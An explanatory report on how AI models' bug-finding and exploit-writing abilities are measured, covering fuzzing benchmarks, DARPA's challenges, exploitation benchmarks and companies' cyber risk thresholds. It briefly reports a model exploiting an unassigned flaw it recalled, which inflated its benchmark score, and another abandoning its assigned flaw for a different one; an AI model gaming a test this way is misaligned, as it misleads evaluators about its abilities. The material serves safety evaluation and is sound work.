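Known-answer tests need software with known bugs, and the most realistic are bugs that people have already found and fixed. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) put 118 of these back into current versions of seven widely used programs, including the cryptography library OpenSSL and the database SQLite. By 2026 Magma had grown to 138 bugs in nine programs.

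For each bug, the researchers found the change that had fixed it and reversed that change in the latest version of the program. They worked by hand, reading the original bug reports to understand exactly what made the program fail. They then added a marker, which they call a canary, just before the faulty code. The canary records two things:

- **Reached:** the program has got to the faulty code.
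- **Triggered:** the conditions for the fault are also present.

In the photo app, any album would reach the bug, but only an empty one would trigger it. Hazimeh and colleagues add a third stage, detected, for cases where the fuzzer registers a fault. A program can keep running after a fault, so a fuzzer may trigger a bug without detecting it.

These stages help explain why a fuzzer missed a bug. If it never reached the bug, it needs to explore more of the program. If it reached the bug without triggering it, more coverage of the same kind won't help. Because each canary belongs to one bug, testers don't have to guess which crashes share a cause.

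The canaries could guide a fuzzer to the bugs it is being tested on. Many fuzzers look for new branches, so an "if" statement in each canary would have added a branch for them to try to reach. The researchers instead wrote the check as a calculation that the program always performs, which adds no branch.

Tests built from old bugs have other drawbacks. Böhme and colleagues point out that such a test favours the tools that found those bugs. A new tool that finds what everyone else missed would get no credit for it. Putting many old bugs into one version of a program can also make them interfere with each other. And developers may tune their tools to a fixed set of bugs, perhaps without realising it.

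When a known-answer test is used on an AI model, the model may have seen the answers during training, a problem called contamination. The bugs in Magma came from public reports and have public fixes. A model trained on those reports or fixes might recognise a bug instead of finding it, and its score would be too high.

### Planting artificial bugs

Testers can avoid some of these problems by adding new bugs themselves. Software can insert hundreds of them, and the testers know where each one is. But artificial bugs may be easier to find than real ones.

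Bundt, Fasano and colleagues checked this in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021) by running eight fuzzers on 20 test programs, using more than 80 years of computing time. Most of the artificial bugs came from LAVA, a system that adds code to crash the program when certain input bytes have a particular value. The programs also contained at least 50 real bugs that people had already reported publicly.

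The fuzzers found thousands of artificial bugs and none of the 50 real ones.

The comparison was not entirely fair. Most of the real bugs corrupt memory without causing an obvious crash, and the researchers had not turned on the software that detects this. All 17 real bugs they examined in tcpdump, a program that analyses network traffic, required command-line options that the experiment did not use, so no input could have triggered them. In another experiment, improved versions of two of the fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in a program called file.

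But the researchers also found that real bugs were often much deeper in the code than artificial ones, which these problems don't explain. In the three programs with known real bugs, about 85% of the 204 artificial bugs were at most one step from code that fuzzers usually reached within an hour. In SQLite, about a third of the code run by inputs known to trigger the real bugs was code that no fuzzer reached in any of the experiments.

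A simple trick could also beat many of the artificial bugs. In the 24-hour experiments, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 bugs on its own. When the researchers gave it a list of the constants that appear in each program, it found 655, because the list contained many of the values that LAVA's bugs were waiting for. LAVA's developers and the researchers had tried to make the bugs harder. Some crashed the program only if three values from the input satisfied an equation such as

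xy − z = C

where C is a fixed number. Several fuzzers set x and y to zero, which left them with a much easier equation.

Bundt and colleagues still think artificial bugs help reveal a fuzzer's strengths and weaknesses. For example, QSYM, a fuzzer that works out mathematically which inputs would reach new code, found the most bugs in 10 of the 16 programs from a bug-finding competition. But a fuzzer that finds 90% of the artificial bugs in a program might find far fewer of the real ones.

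### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest known-answer test of AI systems so far is a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It attracted 42 teams, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help to find and fix vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

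The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in the software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* that people made most of these by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities. The planted vulnerabilities were therefore fairly realistic, but the answers could not have been in the models' training data.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43. DARPA says they patched 68% of the vulnerabilities identified, but 43 is 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. The slides from the results ceremony, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, gave lower percentages because the organisers at first counted 70 planted vulnerabilities.

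The 86% is a true measure of recall, but for seven systems combined. A company that used only one of them would probably find a smaller share of the bugs.

DARPA (2024) reported that teams in the semifinal a year earlier had found 22 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15, or 37% and 25% of the total. The systems had clearly improved since then, but the comparison overstates the improvement. The finalists had larger budgets and could practise in three unscored rounds. The organisers had also dropped a rule that credited a patch only if the team's own system had first proved that the vulnerability existed.

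The teams also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. The organisers had hoped for this, and eight of the tasks contained no planted vulnerability. Maintainers had independently found one of the 18. The teams produced patches for 11 of them, all in Java software.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, which can pay from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because a bounty pays for a vulnerability, while DARPA counted every successful submission as a task, including patches and verdicts on other tools' warnings. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 vulnerabilities they found, although the money also paid for the patches. Neither the $152 nor the $5,000 includes the cost of building the systems.

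### How the competition scored speed and accuracy

The organisers wanted the score to reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the vulnerability | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes it and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on a warning from another tool | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking all the findings about one vulnerability | −7 to 7 |

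For the first three, an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. Bundles could lose points because a wrong link would mislead a developer.

Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. The penalty was negligible if 90% of a system's submissions on a task were correct, but the system lost 6% of its points for the task at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%. These penalties are lenient compared with what maintainers seem to want, but the organisers deliberately kept them low so that teams would be willing to experiment.

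The penalty still decided second place. Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals, lost 16.3 points, with only about 32% of its patches correct. Without the penalties, it would have beaten the security company Trail of Bits. It finished 8.7 points behind and won $1.5 million, half of what Trail of Bits received.

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability, so the scores don't show that Team Atlanta's system was almost twice as good at finding bugs. Trail of Bits and Theori both scored well early on and then largely stalled. The most likely cause was a task that needed about a terabyte of disk space and was based on Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic. Another team's system ran out of memory and produced little except more than 1,200 proofs of the same vulnerability. Several of the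 researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta, but their explanation gives the winner less credit for finding bugs than the scores alone would.

Reliability matters to anyone who wants to use such a system, so including it in the score is reasonable. The score is less useful for judging what the underlying AI models could do. Newer models, such as Mythos Preview, have also appeared since.

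### From a test score to the flaws that remain

Coverage and known-answer tests can both show that one tool did better than another on the same programs. Estimating how many flaws remain in real software takes a further assumption, as the AI Cyber Challenge illustrates. The teams found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities and 18 real ones. If they had also found 86% of the real ones, there would have been about 21 in total:

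18 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 21

Only three would be left if the real vulnerabilities were as easy to find as the planted ones. If the systems had found only 20% of the real ones, 72 would be left. Bundt and colleagues found that artificial bugs can be much easier to find than real ones. The competition's planted vulnerabilities were more realistic than LAVA's, so the error may be smaller, but we can't tell from the results how large it is.

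Coverage is even less help with this. A fuzzer that covers 90% of a program has missed any bugs in the other 10%, but it may also have missed any number of bugs in the code it ran.

Neither method measures who could use a flaw. Magma counts a bug as triggered when the conditions for a fault are present, even if an attacker would gain nothing from it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a team could prove a vulnerability with an input that crashed the program, which doesn't show that an attacker could take control of someone's computer.

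## Exploitability and severity: from a flaw to a working attack

A crash shows that a program has a fault, but not how much damage an attacker could do with it, how likely anyone is to try, or whether anyone has made an attack work. People often treat these as one question, but each has its own measure.

| Measure | What it describes | Main inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How bad the flaw would be if someone used it | How an attacker reaches the flaw, what access they need, what they could damage | 0 to 10 |
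| EPSS | How likely attackers are to use it in the next 30 days | The flaw's age, the product, published exploit code, records of past attacks | 0% to 100% |
| CISA's list | Whether attackers have already used it | Reliable evidence of real attacks | Listed or not |
| Demonstrated exploit | Whether someone has made it work | A working exploit and a system to try it on | Depends on the test |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual measure of severity. An analyst answers a short set of questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account and whether they could read data, change it or shut the system down. A formula turns the answers into a score, and 9 or above counts as critical. Some of the questions are labelled "exploitability", but the analyst can answer them without a working exploit.

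The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model trained on past attacks. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already exploited. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is only weak evidence of safety, since victims often don't know how an attacker got in.

These measures gave conflicting results for Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. Anyone on the internet could use it to read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or secret keys. Working exploits appeared within days, and an attacker took about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. Yet the version of CVSS then in use rated Heartbleed medium, at 5.0, because an attacker could read data but not change it or stop the server. A later version of CVSS gives it 7.5. EPSS, which did not exist in 2014, has estimated the probability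 of attack at above 90%, and Heartbleed is on CISA's list.

The opposite disagreement is more common, since attackers never use most of the flaws that CVSS rates as high or critical.

Experts can also disagree about severity alone. Carlini and colleagues had security contractors review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. The contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. But in Project Glasswing's later and larger sample, reviewers downgraded almost a third of the real flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes 27 findings, of which 14 had the wrong severity, 13 of them too high. According to the article, severity is hard to judge from the code because it depends on how people deploy the software and what access an attacker already has.

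Trying to build an exploit can settle some of these disputes. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system (CVE-2026-4747). Carlini and colleagues write that, from the code alone, they might have expected a standard protection to make the flaw unusable. But the protection did not apply to that code, and the model's exploit gave an attacker complete control of the server.

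A failed attempt to exploit a flaw is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because someone more skilled might succeed. For example, the model also found several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but it could not exploit any of them.

### Automatic exploits before language models

Software could find and exploit unknown flaws without human help as early as 2011. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues ran an automatic system on 14 open-source projects and got 16 working exploits (*AEG*, 2011). Two of them used previously unknown flaws, or zero-days, in the programs expect and htget. All 16 were control-flow hijacks, in which the attacker controls which instructions the program runs next.

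In *PhD Thesis*, Heelan describes the general approach, which he had worked on in 2009. The system writes a formula for the inputs that make a program crash, adds a condition that defines a successful exploit, and uses a mathematical solver to find an input that satisfies both. Heelan says this can work on devices with few protections but was not a realistic way to exploit well-protected software.

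AEG covered two kinds of memory flaw, stack buffer overflows and format-string bugs. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, note that systems of this kind often assumed a particular type of flaw or needed some defences turned off. A talk at the security conference hack.lu (2015) classed them as "Restricted Models". Their purpose was mainly defensive, to identify the bugs that matter for security so that developers could fix those first, as the magazine article *Automatic Exploit Generation* explains.

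DARPA tested the idea on a larger scale in its Cyber Grand Challenge. In the final, in August 2016, seven automatic systems attacked and defended the same programs without human help. The programs ran on DECREE, a simplified operating system that DARPA had built for the contest. They could make only seven kinds of request to the system, compared with more than 300 on Linux. The programs were new, so nobody could look up their flaws.

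In each round, a system's score for a program was:

availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 100 and fell if the system's patched version of the program was slow or broken. Security was 2 if no rival broke into that version and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals the system broke into. Because DARPA multiplied the three numbers, a system whose patch stopped the program from working scored zero, however secure the patch was.

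To count as a break-in, the attacking system had to take control of the program or read secret data from its memory. Crashing the program was not enough. This standard was higher than the one in DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge.

Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. It won despite malfunctioning for much of the contest, so the result is as much evidence of careful defence as of attacking ability. Mayhem then entered the human hacking contest at the DEF CON conference and finished last, behind 14 human teams.

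By 2016, software could find, exploit and patch certain memory flaws without human help, provided that the programs were simple or weakly protected. An AI model that finds and exploits a zero-day by itself is therefore not the first system to do so, but doing it against software with modern defences is a newer achievement.

### ExploitBench: how far a model gets

David Brumley, who worked on both AEG and Mayhem, has since helped design a test for AI models, described in *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026). The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. V8 is a hard target because Google has added defences to it, including a sandbox inside the engine, and the researchers left these on.

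For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable code, a short description and the fix, but no input that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool call. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of money or time because prices and speeds vary widely between AI companies.

They divided exploitation into 16 steps in five tiers, with tier 1 at the top. Several steps involve a "primitive", a reusable ability such as reading a chosen part of memory. The last three columns show the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model completed at least one step in the tier, counting its best results from three attempts.

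| Tier | Steps | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Coverage | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 4: Bug triggering | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 |
| 3: Target-specific primitives, inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| 2: General-purpose primitives, outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1: Control-flow hijack and code execution | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

Mythos Preview executed code of its choice on all 18 flaws for which it reached tier 1. GPT-5.5 hijacked control flow on one flaw but didn't execute code. Six other public models also failed to get past tier 3.

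Tier 5 is a weak measure of a model's ability because the fix shows where the faulty code is. The public models drop most at the sandbox. A test that stopped at crashes would have put GPT-5.5 fairly close to Mythos Preview, with 27 flaws to 37, and missed most of the difference between them.

An automatic checker verifies every step, so a model can't get credit just by claiming success. For the upper tiers, the checker uses new random values and repeats the test three times with memory arranged differently, and the model has to succeed every time. In a review of the main experiment, the researchers found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none had earned credit for it.

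Models stopped making progress with very different amounts of their budget left. Lee and Brumley conclude that their reasoning held the public models back more than the 300-turn limit did. This is plausible, but their other experiments show that the setup matters too. When they added prompts encouraging models to keep going, GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. With OpenAI's own coding software, GPT-5.5 executed code on one flaw, at about a fifth of the usual cost per attempt. These effects are small next to the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the top tier.

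### ExploitGym: whether the exploit works

ExploitGym is larger and covers more kinds of software. Wang and colleagues started with 898 tasks. The updated version has 869, of which 502 concern ordinary programs, 181 V8 and 186 the Linux kernel. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw, which is roughly what a model on ExploitBench has to achieve in tier 4. By default, it doesn't get the fix.

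To succeed, the model must run code it has no permission to run and use it to retrieve a hidden value, called a flag. A model that gets most of the way to an exploit gets no credit. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw rather than an easier one. When the researchers compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts, one agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

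In the main experiment, the researchers gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the main defences off. They then repeated the successful tasks with defences on.

| Model | Flags retrieved by any route | Successes with the intended flaw | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
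| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and over 80% of GPT-5.5's. Mythos Preview had about 30% more successes than GPT-5.5 with defences off, but more than twice as many with them on. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that the two models had looked similar on older tests because both scored close to the maximum.

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the original 898 tasks, or 17%. Its success rate on flaws that can be exploited may be higher, because nobody has a working exploit for every task and some may be impossible. The two-hour limit also lowered its score. In a separate experiment with a six-hour limit, it was still solving new tasks after two hours, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had almost stopped after 30 minutes.

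Results on V8 show how much the choice of flaws and test conditions can affect a model's score. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws (44%) but 17 of the 185 V8 flaws in the original ExploitGym (9%). ExploitBench allowed three attempts and supplied the fix for each flaw. ExploitGym also includes many crashes found by fuzzers, which tend to be harder to exploit than flaws reported by people.

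### Anthropic's scale for crashes

Anthropic uses another five-tier scale, but in the opposite order, from a basic crash at tier 1 to a complete control-flow hijack at tier 5. Unlike in the two tests above, the model must find the flaw as well as exploit it. Anthropic runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters the software, and grades the worst crash from each attempt.

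Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2, a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5, all ten on fully patched software.

A simple count of crashes would therefore show that the new model was somewhat more than twice as good. The severity scale shows that it also achieved hijacks, which the older models had not. Ten hijacks in about 7,000 attempts is still a low rate, although nobody knows how many of the entry points it tried led to an exploitable flaw.

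The success rate was much higher when Anthropic supplied the flaws. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and got partway on 29 more attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 had written two in several hundred attempts. According to Help Net Security, the test allowed five attempts at each of 50 flaws, so the 181 exploits represent 72% of 250 attempts, and many of them attack the same flaws as others.

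### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

Partial credit shows where a model gets stuck. With all-or-nothing scoring, a model could score zero because it fell one step short, refused, or gave up. Wang and colleagues recorded 36 refusals by GPT-5.4, and found that Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it had judged a flaw unexploitable. Opus 4.7 solved only 7 ExploitGym tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6. But on ExploitBench it reached tier 3 on 12 flaws, so it could do more than trigger crashes.

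An average of partial credit can hide whether a model produced any working exploits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model earns full credit for a flaw on ExploitBench if it executes code, and otherwise one sixteenth for each step completed. A model that completed all nine steps in the lowest three tiers on every flaw but never left the sandbox would score 9 ÷ 16, or 56%. A model that executed code on 23 of the 41 flaws and achieved nothing on the rest would also score 56%, but it would be much more useful to an attacker.

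Organisations also combine results from repeated attempts differently. OpenAI counts every step that a model completed in any of five attempts, while Epoch AI reports an average across attempts. The same model can therefore have two ExploitBench scores. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) avoids part of the problem by reporting the share of attempts that reach the top two tiers.

All-or-nothing scores have a clearer meaning, but they depend on how testers define success. ExploitGym counts only unauthorised code execution, so a Heartbleed exploit, which reads secrets without running code, would score zero.

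ExploitGym's judge, unlike ExploitBench, guards against crediting a model for exploiting the wrong flaw. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead executed code using a different V8 flaw that it recalled. OpenAI warns that cases like this may have inflated the model's perfect score.

### Why both traditions need exploits

A software maintainer wants to know whether a particular flaw is dangerous. Lee and Brumley suggest using their tiers to sort incoming reports, treating a flaw as less urgent if an AI model can only use it to crash the program than if the model can use it to escape the sandbox. This gives the maintainer direct evidence of the danger, which neither CVSS nor EPSS requires.

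Someone assessing a model's danger can run the same experiment, but needs to count successes with any flaw, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw lets them in. For Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, that figure is 226 flags. Maintainers need to know about the intended flaw, so the 157 successes that used it are more useful to them. In some of the other 69 cases, the model rejected the flaw it had been given as useless and searched for a new one.

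Bug counts can't replace this kind of evidence, because finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separate abilities. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained well behind Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, at exploiting them.

Better exploit-writing by AI could also make some older measures less reliable. EPSS is trained on attacks from a time when writing an exploit usually took scarce expertise. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview needed hours for work that used to take weeks. If attackers get similar tools, they may start using flaws they would once have ignored, and EPSS would underestimate the danger until its data included these new attacks.

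### From one component to an organisation

ExploitBench tests V8 by itself, not a complete browser. Cheng and colleagues compare reaching the top tier to taking control of one browser tab. Suppose an attacker controls a tab on an accountant's laptop and wants the company's payroll data. They still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox, gain more control of the laptop, find and get into the payroll system, and copy the data without setting off an alarm. The company's security staff could stop them at any step.

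The exploit itself may also need more work before it is usable in a real attack, for example to hide it from security software. Lee and Brumley did not test whether models could do this work, or whether their exploits would work on a slightly different version of V8. Reliability matters because an attacker may get only one try. In at least one case, Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Lee and another expert had discussed the plan it used but dismissed it as too complex.

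An exploit score can also understate the danger to an organisation, because an attacker with a stolen password may not need an exploit.

For these reasons, testers also need to try models on whole networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models broke into a fairly well-secured simulated network in every completed run. But according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

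## Capability thresholds and the threat models behind them

AI companies decide in advance which test results, such as a model breaking into a simulated network, would be bad enough to change their plans, and they publish these thresholds. They do this because a company that sets a threshold after seeing the result may be tempted to put it just above the model's score, especially if a launch is coming up.

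Crossing a capability threshold commits the developer to stronger safeguards, but it doesn't automatically block a release. OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating because it judged the new safeguards sufficient. For models rated Critical, OpenAI also requires stronger safeguards during development, since a model could do damage before anyone outside the company uses it.

### Four kinds of threshold

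The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes capability thresholds from three alternatives. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training used more than a set number of calculations | Easiest to measure | More computing doesn't always mean more danger |
| Capability | The model can find and exploit new flaws in hospital software | Closer to the danger than compute, easier to measure than risk | Hard to know which tests best reflect the danger |
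| Outcome | The model would let a criminal gang shut down a hospital chain | Tied directly to a real harm | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
| Risk | The model raises the yearly chance of such a shutdown by more than one percentage point | Measures the danger itself | Estimates are complex and uncertain |

The Forum suggests that a mixed approach may work better than the capability thresholds most companies use. A developer could use compute to identify the models that need attention, then check whether each one's relevant abilities differ much from those of a reference model.

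In practice, the categories overlap. The Forum classes Google DeepMind's threshold as one of capability, but it refers to "additional expected harm", which is a measure of risk, normally calculated as the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The Forum classes Meta's thresholds as outcomes, although one of them, the automated discovery and exploitation of zero-days, could also be classed as a capability.

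### From a threat model to a threshold

Suppose a developer is worried about attacks on hospitals. It could arrive at a threshold in six steps:

1. Worst outcome: attackers lock the computers of a large hospital chain, which has to cancel operations and turn away ambulances.
2. Actor: a criminal gang that can run existing hacking tools but can't write exploits.
3. Attack steps: the gang gets into one computer, gains administrator rights, spreads to other machines, disables the backups and locks the files.
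4. Bottleneck: the gang can buy software that locks files, but the hospitals install security fixes promptly. To get in, the gang needs a zero-day, which it can neither find nor afford.
5. Ability that would remove the bottleneck: the model can find a zero-day in widely used software and turn it into a working exploit for someone who could do neither.
6. Test: testers give the model up-to-date software of that kind and see whether it produces a working exploit without expert help.

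The fifth step supplies the threshold, and the sixth is how the developer finds out whether a model has crossed it.

For the earlier steps, the Forum recommends that developers look for possible worst outcomes in past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that destroyed data at companies around the world in 2017. Developers can work out the attack steps from public catalogues of hacking techniques such as MITRE ATT&CK. They can find the bottlenecks by running tabletop exercises, in which experts talk through an attack stage by stage.

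A mistake early in the threat model affects the test. If the gang could trick a nurse into revealing her password, it wouldn't need a zero-day, and the developer would be testing for an unnecessary ability.

Threat models also go out of date. A developer that began 2025 thinking of AI mainly as an adviser to hackers would have needed a new threat model by the end of the year. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes two cases that Anthropic investigated that year. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations and demand ransoms within a month, though the criminal still directed much of the work. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

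Meta has published more of this reasoning than most companies. Among other outcomes, it wants to prevent a model from automatically finding critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and exploiting them before defenders can fix them. In its scenario, human experts would need an average of a month or more to find these flaws, and the model finds them quickly or for much less than the black-market price. Meta looks for the ability to reliably find and exploit flaws in large, real programs, which is close to the outcome itself.

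The connection is looser for another of Meta's outcomes, the takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Meta looks for the ability to solve difficult capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text, as well as a professional can. The Forum points out that these challenges give the model a specific target, and that the model may have seen a published solution during training. A model could therefore do well on the challenges and still fail to take over a corporate network.

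### Six companies' thresholds compared

The table divides the companies' thresholds into the same parts. It is based on the Forum's list of the wording in force in January 2026. A dash means the company does not specify that part. OpenAI was still using the same definition of Critical in September, but the other companies may have changed theirs since January.

| Threshold | Attacker | Help from the model | Target | Human involvement | Outcome |
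|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | – | Automates whole attacks, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | "Reasonably hardened", for whole attacks | "Automating", not defined further | Attacks on a larger scale |
| OpenAI, Critical | – | Builds zero-day exploits of all severities, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | None, or only a high-level goal | – |
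| Google DeepMind | – | "Sufficient uplift" | – | – | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic | – | Significantly improves or automates attacks, for example by finding zero-days or writing complex malware | – | Some or none | Sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | – | Carries out the whole attack | Corporate network with best-practice protection | None | Takeover of the network |
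| Meta, Cyber 2 | – | Finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days | Popular software with best-practice security | "Automated", not defined further | Exploits before defenders can fix the flaws |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | "Meaningful uplift", for example by finding zero-days | Includes critical infrastructure | A person attacks with the model's help | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
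| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or an expert with ample resources | Helps the novice exploit major vulnerabilities, or the expert carry out new kinds of attack | Hardened, for the expert | A person attacks with the model's help | – |
| Amazon | Moderate skill, such as an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking | "Material uplift" in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | – | A person attacks with the model's help | – |

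Meta also has a threshold for large-scale scams, and Microsoft has two lower levels.

The Forum finds two main worries behind the different wordings. One is that a model could let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is that it could carry out a complete attack by itself. Amazon's threshold is about the first and OpenAI's Critical level is about the second, so a model can cross one without crossing the other. For example, a model that can guide a computer-science graduate through finding and exploiting a zero-day, but gets stuck whenever she stops giving directions, might cross Amazon's threshold but would fall short of OpenAI's Critical level.

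According to the Forum, the companies say little about skilled, well-funded attackers such as government hacking units. These attackers may gain less from a model because they can already do much of what it does, but they could cause the most harm. Microsoft is an exception because its Critical level covers experts with ample resources. *Toward Risk Thresholds* also lists Google DeepMind and Meta as addressing highly skilled attackers, although neither names an attacker in the thresholds above. If specialists disagree about which attackers these short texts cover, a company's own staff could too.

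The Forum also asks how to add up small effects. A model might make a single attacker only slightly more dangerous but help so many beginners that defenders can't keep up. Most of the thresholds in the table describe what one attacker or one model could do, so they don't clearly cover this case.

### Where finding bugs comes in

All of the six companies except Google DeepMind mention previously unknown vulnerabilities (zero-days) in their thresholds. The Forum describes finding zero-days as a notable jump in ability from exploiting known flaws.

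The companies therefore treat finding bugs as part of what makes a model dangerous, but their thresholds also include conditions that a bug count doesn't measure. The 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 are relevant to several of these thresholds because they were zero-days in popular, well-defended software. But Meta's second threshold also requires reliable exploitation, and Mozilla mostly didn't build exploits. OpenAI's Critical level requires working exploits for many critical systems, and Firefox is only one program. Mozilla's engineers also built the software that directed the search, which makes it harder to claim that the model worked without people.

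None of the six companies defines its threshold as a number of vulnerabilities. A model might find a thousand flaws in abandoned hobby projects without crossing any of these thresholds, but could cross several by finding and exploiting a few flaws in each of many power-grid control systems.

### OpenAI's ratings in 2026

OpenAI's models moved up the company's capability scale quickly. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December, OpenAI was preparing as though each new model could reach High.

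In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking. Its later model GPT-5.6 Sol was also rated High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September it concluded from automated tests and experts' assessments that Astra had reached that level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that by 18 November two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had the same rating.

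The August announcement shows how a company can act on a threshold before it is sure that a model has crossed it. If OpenAI had waited for proof before pausing some of its work on Astra, that work would have continued under the weaker controls for more than three weeks.

Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, so the scale can no longer show whether one of these models is more dangerous than another. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework. OpenAI still used the Critical level in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with its new models on 17 November.

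OpenAI's ratings can't be compared directly with those of other companies. Meta rated the risk from its Code World Model as moderate using its own scale and threat scenarios. Anthropic's threshold had no levels in January, though the company had described tiers of hacking risk in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

### Words without an agreed meaning

Several companies set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, but none of these words has an agreed meaning. If a model cuts the time for an attack from ten days to seven, one company could call that significant and another could disagree. The Forum, whose members wrote these thresholds, accepts that developers have to use their judgement and that this makes the thresholds hard to compare.

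The term "hardened" has the same problem. The Forum finds little agreement on what counts as good security practice, and a test result can depend on which standard is used. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026) describes the AI Security Institute's simulated network as "hardened", but no security team was watching it. Someone who thinks a hardened network must have a team of defenders would draw a weaker conclusion from the same result.

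Precise definitions of such words can go out of date as security practice changes. A company still using its 2020 definition of "hardened" might now be testing its models on networks that any attacker could enter. This is a reason to leave the words somewhat open, but companies could instead update their definitions every year. Meta already gives examples of what it means by best-practice protection, such as a network with every fix installed and a second proof of identity at login.

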